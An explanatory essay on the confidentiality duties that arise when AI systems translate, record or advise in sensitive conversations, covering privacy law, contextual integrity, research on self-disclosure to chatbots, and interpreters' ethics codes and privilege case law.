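# Confidentiality duties of AI systems that translate, record and advise in sensitive conversations

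## What counts as confidential when a machine carries the conversation?

Confidentiality is an obligation not to reveal or misuse what one has learned in trust. Doctors, lawyers, interpreters and therapists owe it under their professional codes, and in some settings the law also lets a person keep a conversation out of court. AI systems now do some of the same work. They translate for patients, write up medical visits, and answer questions that people once took to a professional. An AI intermediary is any AI system that carries, records or helps to form a communication that its user expects to stay within a limited group of people. The provider is the company that runs the service and holds its records. Its obligations come mainly from its terms of service and general privacy law.

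A patient who shares no language with her doctor speaks into a phone app, which turns her speech into text, translates it and reads the translation aloud. To do this, the app sends her words to outside servers. Patients and clinicians commonly use such tools. *Legal, ethical, and policy challenges of artificial intelligence translation tools in healthcare* (Van Kolfschooten, Goosen and colleagues, 2025) cites Dutch research in which 79% of migrants used Google Translate to overcome language barriers in medical settings, and a small British study in which 76.1% of 46 clinicians used online translation platforms with patients.

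In another consulting room, the doctor and patient understand each other well, and a microphone records the visit for an ambient scribe, an AI system that drafts the medical note from the recording. The recording leaves the room even if the patient never touches the device. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues recount that in 2023 attackers stole the health data of nine million US patients from a company that transcribed audio of consultations.

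The last case involves only one person and a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing a fraud investigation, used Anthropic's Claude to work out his possible defence. The FBI later seized the resulting documents from his home, and in *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read them.

### Privacy, confidentiality, privilege and data protection

All of these people would probably call their conversations private. "Private" can refer to at least four kinds of protection, and a conversation may have one without the others.

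Privacy is the widest and least settled of these ideas. In everyday use, it concerns who ought to know what about whom, and a person can violate it without breaking the law. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025), a paper on privacy and language models, gives the example of photographing a stranger on a train, which may be legal but still intrusive. American privacy law is narrower than the everyday idea. *Privacy's Other Path* (Richards and Solove, 2007) traces the law's modern form to an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who wanted to protect the individual's "inviolate personality" against strangers, especially the press and amateur photographers. The law that grew from their article typically stops treating information as private once its owner has exposed it to others.

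A duty of confidentiality protects what people share because of the relationship in which they share it. Richards and Solove show that a good deal of such law existed before 1890, and that English courts later built theirs from *Prince Albert v. Strange*, an 1848 case that Warren and Brandeis had used for a different purpose. In England, a spouse, a friend or a former lover can be liable for passing on a secret. The prevailing American belief is that people who confide in each other take the risk of betrayal. The difference is large for someone typing into a chatbot, because sharing information weakens a claim under the American conception of privacy but is the starting point for one under the English law of confidence.

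Privilege is a rule of evidence that lets a person refuse to disclose certain communications in legal proceedings, or stop someone else from disclosing them. According to the official comment to the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016), which governs lawyers in that state, attorney-client privilege applies when a tribunal tries to compel evidence from the lawyer, and the duty of confidentiality applies everywhere else. For example, a lawyer who gossips about a client at dinner breaches the duty of confidentiality, but privilege is not involved because no tribunal is trying to compel evidence.

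Data-protection law regulates the organisations that hold personal records. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data across sectors, while the United States has separate laws for each sector. The main US law for health is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy rule binds "covered entities", and a doctor is one only if they transmit health information electronically in connection with certain payment and administrative transactions. Whether the rule applies depends on who holds the information and how they do business, not on how intimate the information is, so the same sentence can be covered in a clinic's file but not in a consumer chatbot's log.

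If a patient tells her doctor that she has been drinking heavily, the doctor has a professional duty to keep this secret, nearly every state has a statute on the subject, and HIPAA probably covers the note in her file. Yet the doctor may still have to testify about it in a federal case. When President Biden's former physician invoked a "physician-patient privilege" before a House committee in July 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Access to Personal Health Information* (2025) pointed out that federal courts have never recognised one at common law. HIPAA does not create one either. In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft*, the federal appeals court read the HIPAA rule's provision on litigation as creating only a procedure for getting authority to use medical records and leaving the question of privilege to other law.

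Whether the patient's statement is protected depends on who hears it and which court has the case. Had she said the same thing to a psychotherapist, a federal court would protect it, because the Supreme Court recognised that privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996. In a state court, the doctor might also have been able to keep it confidential. Most states recognise a physician-patient privilege, though the exceptions vary widely, according to the evidence treatise chapter *§ 40.02 Physician-Patient Privilege*. If she had typed it into a chatbot, no professional duty would have applied, though she would feel about as exposed if it got out. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that AI companies have no such duty.

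### Conduit, recorder, adviser, agent

When a conversation involves a machine, the protections that could apply depend partly on who the parties are, which depends on what the machine is doing.

A translation app is a conduit between a patient and a doctor, and neither means to tell the app's provider anything. A human interpreter in the same role would hear every word without counting as an outsider. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) note that clients who can afford human translators to talk with their lawyers keep their privilege, and they worry that a defendant who relies on an AI translator will not.

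Nobody in the room is speaking to an AI scribe, and the conversation would have taken place without it. The scribe adds a record of what was said and a new party that holds that record. An audio recording also keeps details that a doctor would leave out of handwritten notes, such as a patient's remark about a brother-in-law.

When a chatbot serves as confidant or adviser, the user addresses the machine itself. Cheon and colleagues describe this user as usually both the source of the information and the person it concerns. A company operates the AI model and retains the conversation. Lawyers disagree about whether the user has thereby told anyone anything. Curl and Kshirsagar think AI tools should be treated like other software. Courts do not automatically strip a document of confidentiality because a client stored it in the cloud, and the chatbot and the cloud service may be the same system.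 The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* takes the opposite view. Curl and Kshirsagar have the stronger argument on the engineering. But a chatbot, unlike a word processor, replies, and its replies can draw out things the user had not planned to write, so the comparison with storage seems incomplete as an account of what people are doing when they confide.

An agent is an AI system that acts for its user with access to files, messages and other tools. It can read an inbox, fill in a form or write to a third party, so it both receives and sends information. It also handles confidential information from people who never chose to use it. If a woman emails a friend about her miscarriage and an agent sorts the friend's mail, the agent's provider may now have the message too, even though she never accepted the provider's terms of service.

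Translator, recorder and adviser are roles rather than product categories. The same general-purpose chatbot can translate a discharge summary and later discuss a divorce.

### Contextual integrity

The theory of privacy that researchers most often apply to such cases is contextual integrity, developed by the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) explains that a practice respects privacy when the information flows it generates conform to the legitimate norms of their social context, such as health care, education or friendship. Privacy in this sense does not require secrecy. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because information is supposed to flow that way.

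The theory describes every flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information (such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary), and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, such as in confidence, with consent, because the law requires it, or in exchange for money. Nissenbaum insists on all five because a description that omits one is ambiguous. In two large studies, she and Kirsten Martin asked people to judge short invented scenarios and found that people's privacy expectations depend on each element.

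Here are the five for the patient with the translation app, beside the same visit without it.

| Element | Patient and doctor share a language | They use a free translation app |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Patient | Patient |
| Recipient | Doctor | Doctor and the app's provider |
| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Type of information | Symptoms and medical history | The same, as speech and as text |
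| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | In confidence as far as the doctor is concerned; on the provider's terms as far as the provider is concerned |

When a doctor and patient use a translation app, the provider's terms matter most. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues found that Google's policy allowed the company to analyse use of Translate in order to improve the service, and that users of the free web and app versions could not fully opt out. So the company also receives the patient's words, under different conditions from the doctor.

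Nissenbaum treats a departure from settled norms as a violation on its face, then asks whether the new flow of information might still be justified by the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. There is a strong case for the app. The realistic alternative is often no interpreter, and a patient who cannot describe her pain gets worse care, which defeats the purpose of medicine more directly than a privacy breach does. But Nissenbaum also notes that, in health care generally, patients who fear that information will reach the wrong parties may lie to their doctors or stay away. Both concerns can be met. These apps translate by sending speech to a server, but keeping it afterwards to improve the product is a separate choice that the patient's need for a translation does not justify.

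This example is also a slightly awkward fit for the theory. The provider is the same recipient whether it discards the sentence after translating it or trains a model on it, and none of the five elements separately covers how a recipient uses the information. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged her to add use as another element, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. For now, limits on use have to be part of the transmission principle.

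A harder problem is that the theory starts from established norms, and there may be none for confiding in a chatbot. Translation has an obvious human counterpart in the interpreter, but for chatbots Cheon and colleagues had to choose a baseline. Theirs is that a company should use a conversation only to generate responses and must justify any other use. They say this is a normative choice, not a norm they observed among users. They compare AI conversations with confidential counselling, private messages and online posts, each of which resembles the chatbot in one respect and differs in another. Someone who thinks online posts are the closest match will expect much less discretion from the provider than someone who thinks counselling is.

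### Who could owe the duty

Even when people agree on how information should flow, someone has to be responsible for keeping to that agreement. The responsibility could fall to the model, through its behavior, to the provider, or to the professional or institution that uses the tool.

Nobody can sue a model or strike it off a professional register, so a model's "duty" is a specification for its behaviour. It covers what the system includes in its outputs, such as whether an agent booking a restaurant mentions its user's medication. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu review several attempts to build in such restraint, including one that gives an agent access only to the data its task requires. This restraint does not affect storage, so the servers can keep the whole transcript even if the model never repeats a secret. Nor can a provider recall an email that its agent sent to the wrong person by deleting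 everything it holds.

The provider controls storage, staff access and reuse, and it is a legal person subject to court orders. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational AI should meet a fiduciary standard, the duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client or a physician owes a patient. Erickson answers the objection that a tool cannot owe loyalty by saying that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. No such duty currently exists. Van Kolfschooten and colleagues found that Google Translate's policies left users responsible for safe use and gave no contact point for complaints about translation errors.

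The duties that professionals and institutions already have extend to the tools they choose. North Dakota's rule requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information, taking into account its sensitivity, the likelihood of disclosure and the cost of further safeguards. Hospitals make similar judgements. A US healthcare organisation cut off a clinical decision tool after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). *Using artificial intelligence based language interpretation in non-urgent paediatric emergency consultations* raises the possibility that a hospital would be vicariously liable, or legally responsible for its employees' acts, if clinicians used Google Translate without approval.

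An institution can instead select the tool and set the conditions itself, which lets patients hold the institution to account. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Monash Health, an Australian network where 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home, is developing and testing a translation system with the company Heidi, starting with ten languages.

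A migrant who translates with an app on her own phone is not protected by her doctor's duty of confidentiality, or not in the same way. Her doctor may still owe her some care about what is said into the app, but no professional chose it or read its terms. Curl and Kshirsagar find the same gap in legal ethics. The American Bar Association's guidance on software and generative AI addresses lawyers, so it doesn't cover a client who uses a chatbot alone. In both situations, the provider is the only party left that could owe a duty of confidentiality, and at present it has not taken one on.

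## Do people tell machines more than they tell people?

The lack of a duty on the provider matters more if people confide freely in machines, as users of one of the earliest chatbots seem to have done. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* says it used syntactic and substitution rules, which could, for example, turn a user's statement into a question. Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. When he suggested looking through people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts.

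Clinicians and survey researchers were soon using computers to ask about drugs, sex and suicide. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work. In a 1973 study, people gave a computer more honest answers about suicidal thoughts than they gave in a traditional assessment. A 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people generally disclose more when a computer asks the questions, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatised. But people also report more drinking, drug use and sexual partners when they fill in a paper questionnaire alone than when an interviewer asks. They are also more honest with an interviewer if they can write the answer on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. So some of the computer's advantage probably came from not having a person watching.

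### Who seems to be listening

Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and their colleagues tested this by varying what people believed about their interviewer. They recruited 239 adults through Craigslist to talk with an animated character, which asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, nodded, and offered sympathy. The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the character, and told the others that a colleague in another room was watching and controlling it. In fact, software ran some of the interviews and a person ran the rest, regardless of what the participant had been told.

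Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a human was operating it (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6). They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others (56.3 and 59.8). Whether a human or a computer actually ran the character made no difference to either score. Gratch and colleagues report standardised effect sizes (the gap between the groups relative to the spread of scores) of 0.75 for fear and 0.37 for impression management. The first figure seems inconsistent with the paper's other statistics, which imply about 0.4, so both effects look modest.

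These scores show how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. One participant who had heard about the human operator said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The team's journal article, summarised in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company*, also reports that observers rated the computer group as more willing to disclose.

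The analysis covers only 154 of the 239 recruits, partly because the team dropped people who misidentified who controlled the character. Such exclusions can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. More importantly for confidentiality, the experiment changed only who seemed to be watching at the time. The researchers promised both groups anonymity and collected no data on trust or privacy. Someone typing to a chatbot may feel just as unobserved, even though the provider can keep the conversation and read it later.

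Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner published a similar comparison in 2018 and found that people disclosed as much to a supposed chatbot as to a supposed person. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, the study's 98 participants used an online chat platform. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho explains that they all talked to a person, because chatbots of the time could not respond well to emotional disclosure. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot, and asked everyone to discuss either their feelings about a problem or their schedule for the day. Those who discussed their feelings felt better and more understood than those who discussed their schedules, and the benefit was the same whether they were told their partner was a chatbot or a person.

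That result is weaker evidence of equal disclosure than it sounds, because with about 49 people on each side, the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Lucas's team found. Ho (2018) also reports in her dissertation that people could disclose differently to a person than to a chatbot. The settings may also explain part of the disagreement. Ho's participants typed to a stranger they couldn't see, so they may have had little fear of judgement to lose when told the partner was a chatbot.

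### Where the effect disappears or reverses

Fear of judgement should matter most when what people disclose could seriously harm them. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017), US service members who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than on the official health form, which goes into their military records, or on an anonymous version of it. In a second, larger sample, the difference was not statistically significant. Because the study compared the virtual interviewer only with forms, it doesn't show what service members would have told a human interviewer.

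Studies that compare machines with people often find little or no difference in what people disclose. In *Digital Confessions*, 286 participants rated their disclosures as equally intimate whether they made them to a chatbot or a human. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) uses data from three laboratory experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which people answered aloud personal questions asked by a human, a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) reports that the themes of their answers did not differ significantly between the three. However, the experimenters' questions largely set the themes, so this is a weak test of whether people hold things back.

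In medicine the effect can reverse. For *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Everyone got the same script, but the questioner was a doctor in the room, a doctor on a chat screen, or a chatbot. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor on the screen and 3.85 for the chatbot. The difference between the doctor in the room and the chatbot had an effect size of 0.59, larger than the effects in Lucas's experiment and in the opposite direction.

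The smaller gap between the chatbot and the online doctor was not significant, and it would be hard to interpret anyway, because many people in the online doctor group apparently didn't believe the doctor was real. Asked whether they had chatted with a machine, they averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group. The remaining comparison, with a doctor in the room, changes the medium as well as the listener. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that patients see AI as lacking accountability and moral agency. A simpler possible explanation is that someone who hears voices wants to tell a person who can treat them. Either way, participants were predicting what they would do in an imagined scene, and people may predict this poorly.

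*Tapping into Key Drivers* also lacks a human comparison. Its 216 participants imagined giving health information to ChatGPT and were less willing to do so when the information was more sensitive. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people take their worst secrets to chatbots, but we can't tell whether willingness would have fallen further with a doctor.

Calling the listener a machine can also make people less open. PsyPost reported in November 2025 on an experiment in which people disclosed more to a chatbot when the researchers introduced it as human, even though participants knew it was not. The researchers described the effects as modest. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one after a deep conversation, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as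 human. Closeness is not the same as disclosure, but both results suggest that the machine label may make a listener seem less worth confiding in, even if it also makes people feel less judged.

Usage data show that people share a great deal with real chatbots. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) draws on 102,627 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had shared by link and search engines had indexed. Such collections include no conversations between people for comparison, and people who create a shareable link may not be typical. A DuckDuckGo survey addresses the question more directly. According to 9to5Mac's *DuckDuckGo survey highlights how much personal information users share with AI*, almost a third of users had shared something with an AI that they would keep from the people around them and from their doctors, as had 56% of those who called themselves AI enthusiasts. DuckDuckGo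 markets itself on privacy and has an interest in the result, but even a much lower figure would mean that many people have confided something to a chatbot and to nobody else.

People seem to tell machines more than they tell other people when shame or fear of punishment is the main thing keeping them quiet, but this is doubtful when the listener's ability to help matters more.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

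The explanation with the most experimental support is that people fear judgement less when talking to a machine, but this depends on the user. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational interfaces, notes that people often hold back because they feel judged by the system itself. In a survey of 2,400 people, Shibuya's *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found that those who saw the AI as non-human and its reasoning as similar to their own had about 11 times the baseline group's odds of having made deep disclosures. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't show whether they saw the AI this way before they confided in it. People who confide in a chatbot for months may come to feel that it thinks as they do.

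A sense of anonymity can also lead people to tell machines more. Weisband and Kiesler wrote of "an illusion of privacy, the impression that responses 'disappear' into the computer". Later researchers describe a related mental shortcut, the machine heuristic, by which people assume that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* cites work by Sundar and Kim in which people who held this belief more strongly were more likely to give a machine personal information. The belief is less reasonable for a chatbot account linked to a name and a payment card than it may have been for an anonymous questionnaire.

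Availability can also affect how much people tell machines, but most experiments can't detect this because they give every participant someone to talk to. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, note that about 60% of US mental health professionals have no openings for new patients. Their interviewees found chatbots more accessible and less intimidating than professional care. Someone awake at three in the morning might be willing to tell a therapist just as much as a chatbot, but only the chatbot is available then. A chatbot's provider could therefore hold more confidences than any professional, even if people were no franker with machines in any single conversation.

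Chatbots can also ask for detail. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) built one to interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. They instructed it to "elicit a concrete personal story", and a second AI module checked whether each answer had covered the required follow-up topics before the interview could move on. Participants could skip questions, but they still gave identifying details the research did not need. Some of them could edit their transcripts afterwards. When they edited freely, they sometimes added new disclosures, but software that highlighted names, places and dates helped them remove identifying information without making their answers less useful.

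*Alter egos alter engagement* also found that participants disclosed more to a chatbot, and in greater depth, when prompted to take another person's perspective. Whoever builds a chatbot therefore partly decides how much people reveal to it. A provider that designs its product to draw out personal stories has a weaker case for treating those disclosures as the user's own choice.

### What users think happens to their words

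Many users confide in chatbots without expecting confidentiality. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users. 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents rated them more sensitive than email or social media posts. On average, respondents doubted that the conversations would stay private. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% legal questions. This can be consistent, since a person with a worrying symptom and no doctor may see the risk and ask anyway.

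Tran and colleagues also showed each person 30 short scenarios in which their ChatGPT conversations were shared with someone else. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including the recipient, the purpose, and whether the user had consented. Informed consent, anonymisation, and the removal of identifying details made the sharing more acceptable. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising.

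The hospital and the advertiser scored alike, which is hard to reconcile with contextual integrity, a theory that treats the recipient as one of the five elements of any information flow. It also fits poorly with Martin and Nissenbaum's finding that people's expectations depend on all five. Tran and colleagues suggest that respondents may have objected to sharing no matter who received the data. If so, the two recipients scored alike because people had expected their conversations to go to neither.

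Other users do believe the law protects them. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month, and left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting unusually cautious people. Some wrongly thought HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covered what they typed. Participants tended to take humanlike empathy as a sign of humanlike accountability. They also worried less about emotional disclosures than about financial or location data, a pattern Kwesi and colleagues call "intangible vulnerability". A small interview study can't show how common these mistakes are, but the mistake about HIPAA is serious because these people were relying on a protection that did not exist.

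Correcting users' misunderstandings about chatbot data practices might not change much. The participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) varied widely in what they knew about these practices, and those who knew more were not reliably more careful. Their options depended on the settings the companies offered. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), about half of the participants wanted to know who could access their conversations, and one wanted independent checks that companies delete data as promised. Users can't easily check access or deletion themselves.

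### One disclosure, two recipients

People can be unusually open with a chatbot and unusually worried about it because they have two listeners. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* after interviewing 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they told assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Participants included people who were blind, deaf or hard of hearing, and people with physical disabilities, chronic illness or mental health conditions. All used an assistant at least twice a week or had done so before cutting back. Taheri, who uses a wheelchair, conducted the 44- to 86-minute interviews and told participants about her own disability.

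Participants usually disclosed a need instead of a diagnosis. One blind participant told the assistant about using a screen reader and asked it to leave out asterisks. Another participant mentioned a wheelchair when looking for places to go but never named the condition. People gave a diagnosis when the question was medical, or when they expected it to save them a long explanation.

Six participants felt freer or found it easier to tell things to an assistant than to a person. One of them, who is blind, would rather tell an AI than a rideshare driver, because drivers had cancelled rides after learning of the disability. All six knew that a company was behind the assistant. Two had concerns about the company, but neither said these concerns affected what they disclosed about disability. Three other participants thought mainly about the company and told the assistant less than they would tell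 a person they trusted. One of these three was thinking of past data breaches and doubted that leaving out a name would prevent identification.

Taheri and colleagues argue that both groups applied the norms they use with people but had different recipients in mind. The first group imagined a discreet helper who needs the facts, and the second imagined an institution that stores them. A participant with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder fitted neither group. After an early exchange in which ChatGPT's answers had seemed unsupportive of their pride in being disabled, this person used it without an account so that it could not build up a picture of them and judge them.

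People could also start to think about the company after they had disclosed something. One participant had written their disability into an assistant's permanent instructions to avoid explaining it again. When they were quickly rejected for an internship at the company that made one of the assistants they used, they wondered whether someone there had looked at their history. There was no evidence that anyone had, but patients would rarely have reason to suspect a doctor of the same thing.

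Memory features, which carry information from one conversation into later ones, complicated the split. Seven participants welcomed them because they no longer had to repeat themselves, which matters to someone who types slowly. But the assistants also brought up information where it did not belong. One participant with muscular dystrophy had mentioned that caregivers prepared things in the morning, and after that every reminder to drink water included advice about caregivers loosening the bottle cap. The assistant also brought up this participant's dietary information when they asked where to have dinner with a friend. Some participants kept separate accounts or checked what the assistant had stored, and one learned only during the interview that assistants remember anything.

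Five participants, from both sides of the split, were more comfortable with a company reusing their information if it was not tied to their identity and served a shared purpose such as research. Tran's respondents wanted something similar. But the study had only 12 participants, most of them experienced with technology, so it can show how some people reason but not how common that reasoning is. Two of the three who focused on the company were also among the lightest users, so the split may partly reflect experience.

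Taheri and colleagues cite a larger 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, which suggests that people outside this group make the same distinction. In that survey, 60% of respondents would prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if the images went to a technology company. Some people who dislike those terms will use the AI anyway. One cautious participant in Taheri's study, who is blind, had a sighted spouse and a paid service to read things aloud, and acknowledged having "available resources that other people don't have".

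## What do interpreters, doctors and lawyers owe the people they serve?

Someone who pays a person to read letters aloud or interpret at an appointment also reveals private matters to a stranger, but that stranger usually belongs to a profession with written confidentiality rules. Doctors and lawyers have similar rules, and the law adds others, including privilege.

### What interpreters promise

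In a hospital, the interpreter is often the only person who understands everything the others say. In *A National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care* (2004), the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US professional body, describes this as a position of tremendous power. The code requires interpreters to keep what they learn "within the treating team", meaning the people at one facility who are mainly responsible for the patient's care. A freelance interpreter who follows a patient to a second hospital needs the patient's explicit permission to tell the new doctors what she heard at the first. She also can't assume she may tell relatives, even if families in the patient's culture usually share such information.

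An interpreter may sometimes tell a doctor something without the patient's permission. If she remembers that the patient is allergic to a drug the new doctor is about to prescribe, the council advises her to encourage the patient to mention it, and to consider telling the doctor herself only if that fails and silence could cause serious harm. Patients also confide in interpreters in the waiting room and ask them not to tell the doctor. The council wants interpreters to explain that they will interpret everything anyone says in front of the doctor. It adds that they may have to pass on a dangerous secret anyway, because their promise of confidentiality mainly concerns people outside the treating team, so a healthcare interpreter is not really a separate confidant. These details are less settled. About 500 people answered the council's survey on a draft of the code, and they largely agreed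 on the principles but disputed the commentary on how to apply them.

Conference interpreters have a stricter rule. The *Code of professional ethics* (2014) of the International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) requires members to keep "the strictest secrecy" towards everyone about anything they learn at a meeting closed to the public, and lists no exceptions. The standards reproduced in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* bar contract interpreters in US federal courts from commenting publicly on a case, even when the information is not confidential. An interpreter would break this rule by telling a reporter that a witness had seemed evasive in open court. The rule protects impartiality more than privacy. For the same reason, court interpreters must disclose any earlier involvement with the parties and may not give legal advice.

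Several of the codes restrict use as well as disclosure. An interpreter who buys shares using what she learned at a merger negotiation breaks AIIC's ban on personal gain from confidential information, even if she tells nobody. In the United States, the *NAD-RID Code of Professional Conduct* (2005), written by the National Association of the Deaf and the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf, also forbids sign-language interpreters to use what they learn to benefit organisations they belong to. Contextual integrity has no separate element for use, but interpreters' codes have restricted it for years.

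Interpreters often take notes to remember what a speaker said. The NAD-RID code recommends shredding notes or keeping them in locked files, and NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) warns against leaving them in public view. NCIHC's *Confidentiality*, part of a draft revision of the healthcare code, prompts interpreters to check that they can completely erase their notes and any other record of the encounter once it ends.

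The exceptions to confidentiality vary more than the duty itself. Examples in the NAD-RID code are laws that require people to report abuse or threats of suicide, and subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or produce records. Under the code, interpreters should also tell their clients when the law requires disclosure. Canon 5 of Iowa's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* allows a court interpreter to disclose what is necessary to prevent imminent death or bodily harm. The Indiana Courts expect an interpreter who learns of a threat of imminent harm to report it immediately to an authority within the judicial system. A Canadian code for sign-language interpreters, the *Code of Ethics & Guidelines for Professional Conduct*, permits disclosure only when the client authorises it or the law orders it, so a threat alone is not enough.

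Professional bodies can punish interpreters who break these rules. Under the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf's *Ethical Practices System Policy and Enforcement Procedures* (2024), a breach of confidentiality can lead to a reprimand or the loss of certification. The registry sets no time limit on complaints and can act even after an interpreter retires. But it can discipline only its members and people who hold or seek its credentials, so it has no power over a relative outside these groups who interprets at an appointment.

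### Why an interpreter does not destroy privilege

A client who talks to a lawyer in front of an outsider usually loses attorney-client privilege, because the conversation was not confidential. Interpreters have been an exception since at least 1791, when an English court decided *Du Barré v. Livette*. A Frenchman had spoken to his lawyer through an interpreter, and the court did not let the interpreter testify about the conversation over the client's objection. In *State v. Loponio* (1913), a New Jersey court described this case and explained that a client who reasonably needs someone to carry his words deserves the same protection against betrayal by that person as against betrayal by the lawyer.

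In the Connecticut case *Goddard v. Gardner* (1859), a client had spoken to a lawyer in front of the lawyer's son, who had nothing to do with the practice. The court said that attorney-client privilege extended beyond the lawyer only to interpreters and to the clerks and agents a lawyer employs on the client's business, so it did not cover what the son heard. The court reasoned that a client who lets an unneeded outsider listen has confided in that person as well as in the lawyer.

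Because the exception rests on necessity, the interpreter does not have to be a professional. The law firm McGuireWoods describes *Farahmand v. Jamshidi* (2005), in which a federal court held that a client kept the privilege even though his son-in-law interpreted at a meeting with the lawyers. The son-in-law answered to no professional body, but the privilege came from the relationship between the client and the lawyers, and it covered him because they needed him to communicate.

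Some lawyers have turned away deaf people because they believed that a sign-language interpreter would compromise privilege. The New York State Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 1053* (2015), which responded to an inquiry about such lawyers, noted that courts had repeatedly held otherwise. It concluded that a lawyer who needs an interpreter to communicate effectively with a client has an ethical duty to use one. It also told lawyers to make sure the interpreter understands the need for secrecy, and suggested taking more care when the interpreter is a relative or friend rather than a professional.

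Privilege belongs to the client, so an interpreter can't waive it by agreeing to testify. In *United States v. Salamanca* (2003), a case in federal district court in South Dakota, prosecutors wanted an interpreter named Carlos Bernadino to testify as an expert about his translation of a secretly recorded phone call. Bernadino had interpreted about twenty hours of private meetings between the defendant, Marcos Salamanca, and his lawyer, and had heard Salamanca's own explanation of the call. The judge disqualified him because the risk that he would disclose what he had heard in the meetings was too high, even though prosecutors were asking only about the recording.

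The protection covers only the communication the interpreter is there to help with. *What is “privilege”?* (2023), by the court interpreter Janis Palma for the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, describes a Texas case in which a defendant told his court-appointed interpreter, in Spanish, that he would kill the prosecutor. The appeals court held that the threat was not privileged, because he had not made it to obtain legal advice. The protection also doesn't cover what an interpreter saw of the events in the case. Advocate Magazine's *Can your client’s helper join the meeting?* gives the example of a boyfriend who interprets for an injured client in California. The client's conversation with the lawyer remains privileged, but the other side can ask the boyfriend what he saw when the injury happened.

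### Doctors and medical records

Doctors have promised secrecy since the Hippocratic oath. Modern professional codes still require confidentiality but allow more exceptions. In the United States, HIPAA adds detailed rules on who may use medical information and for what purposes.

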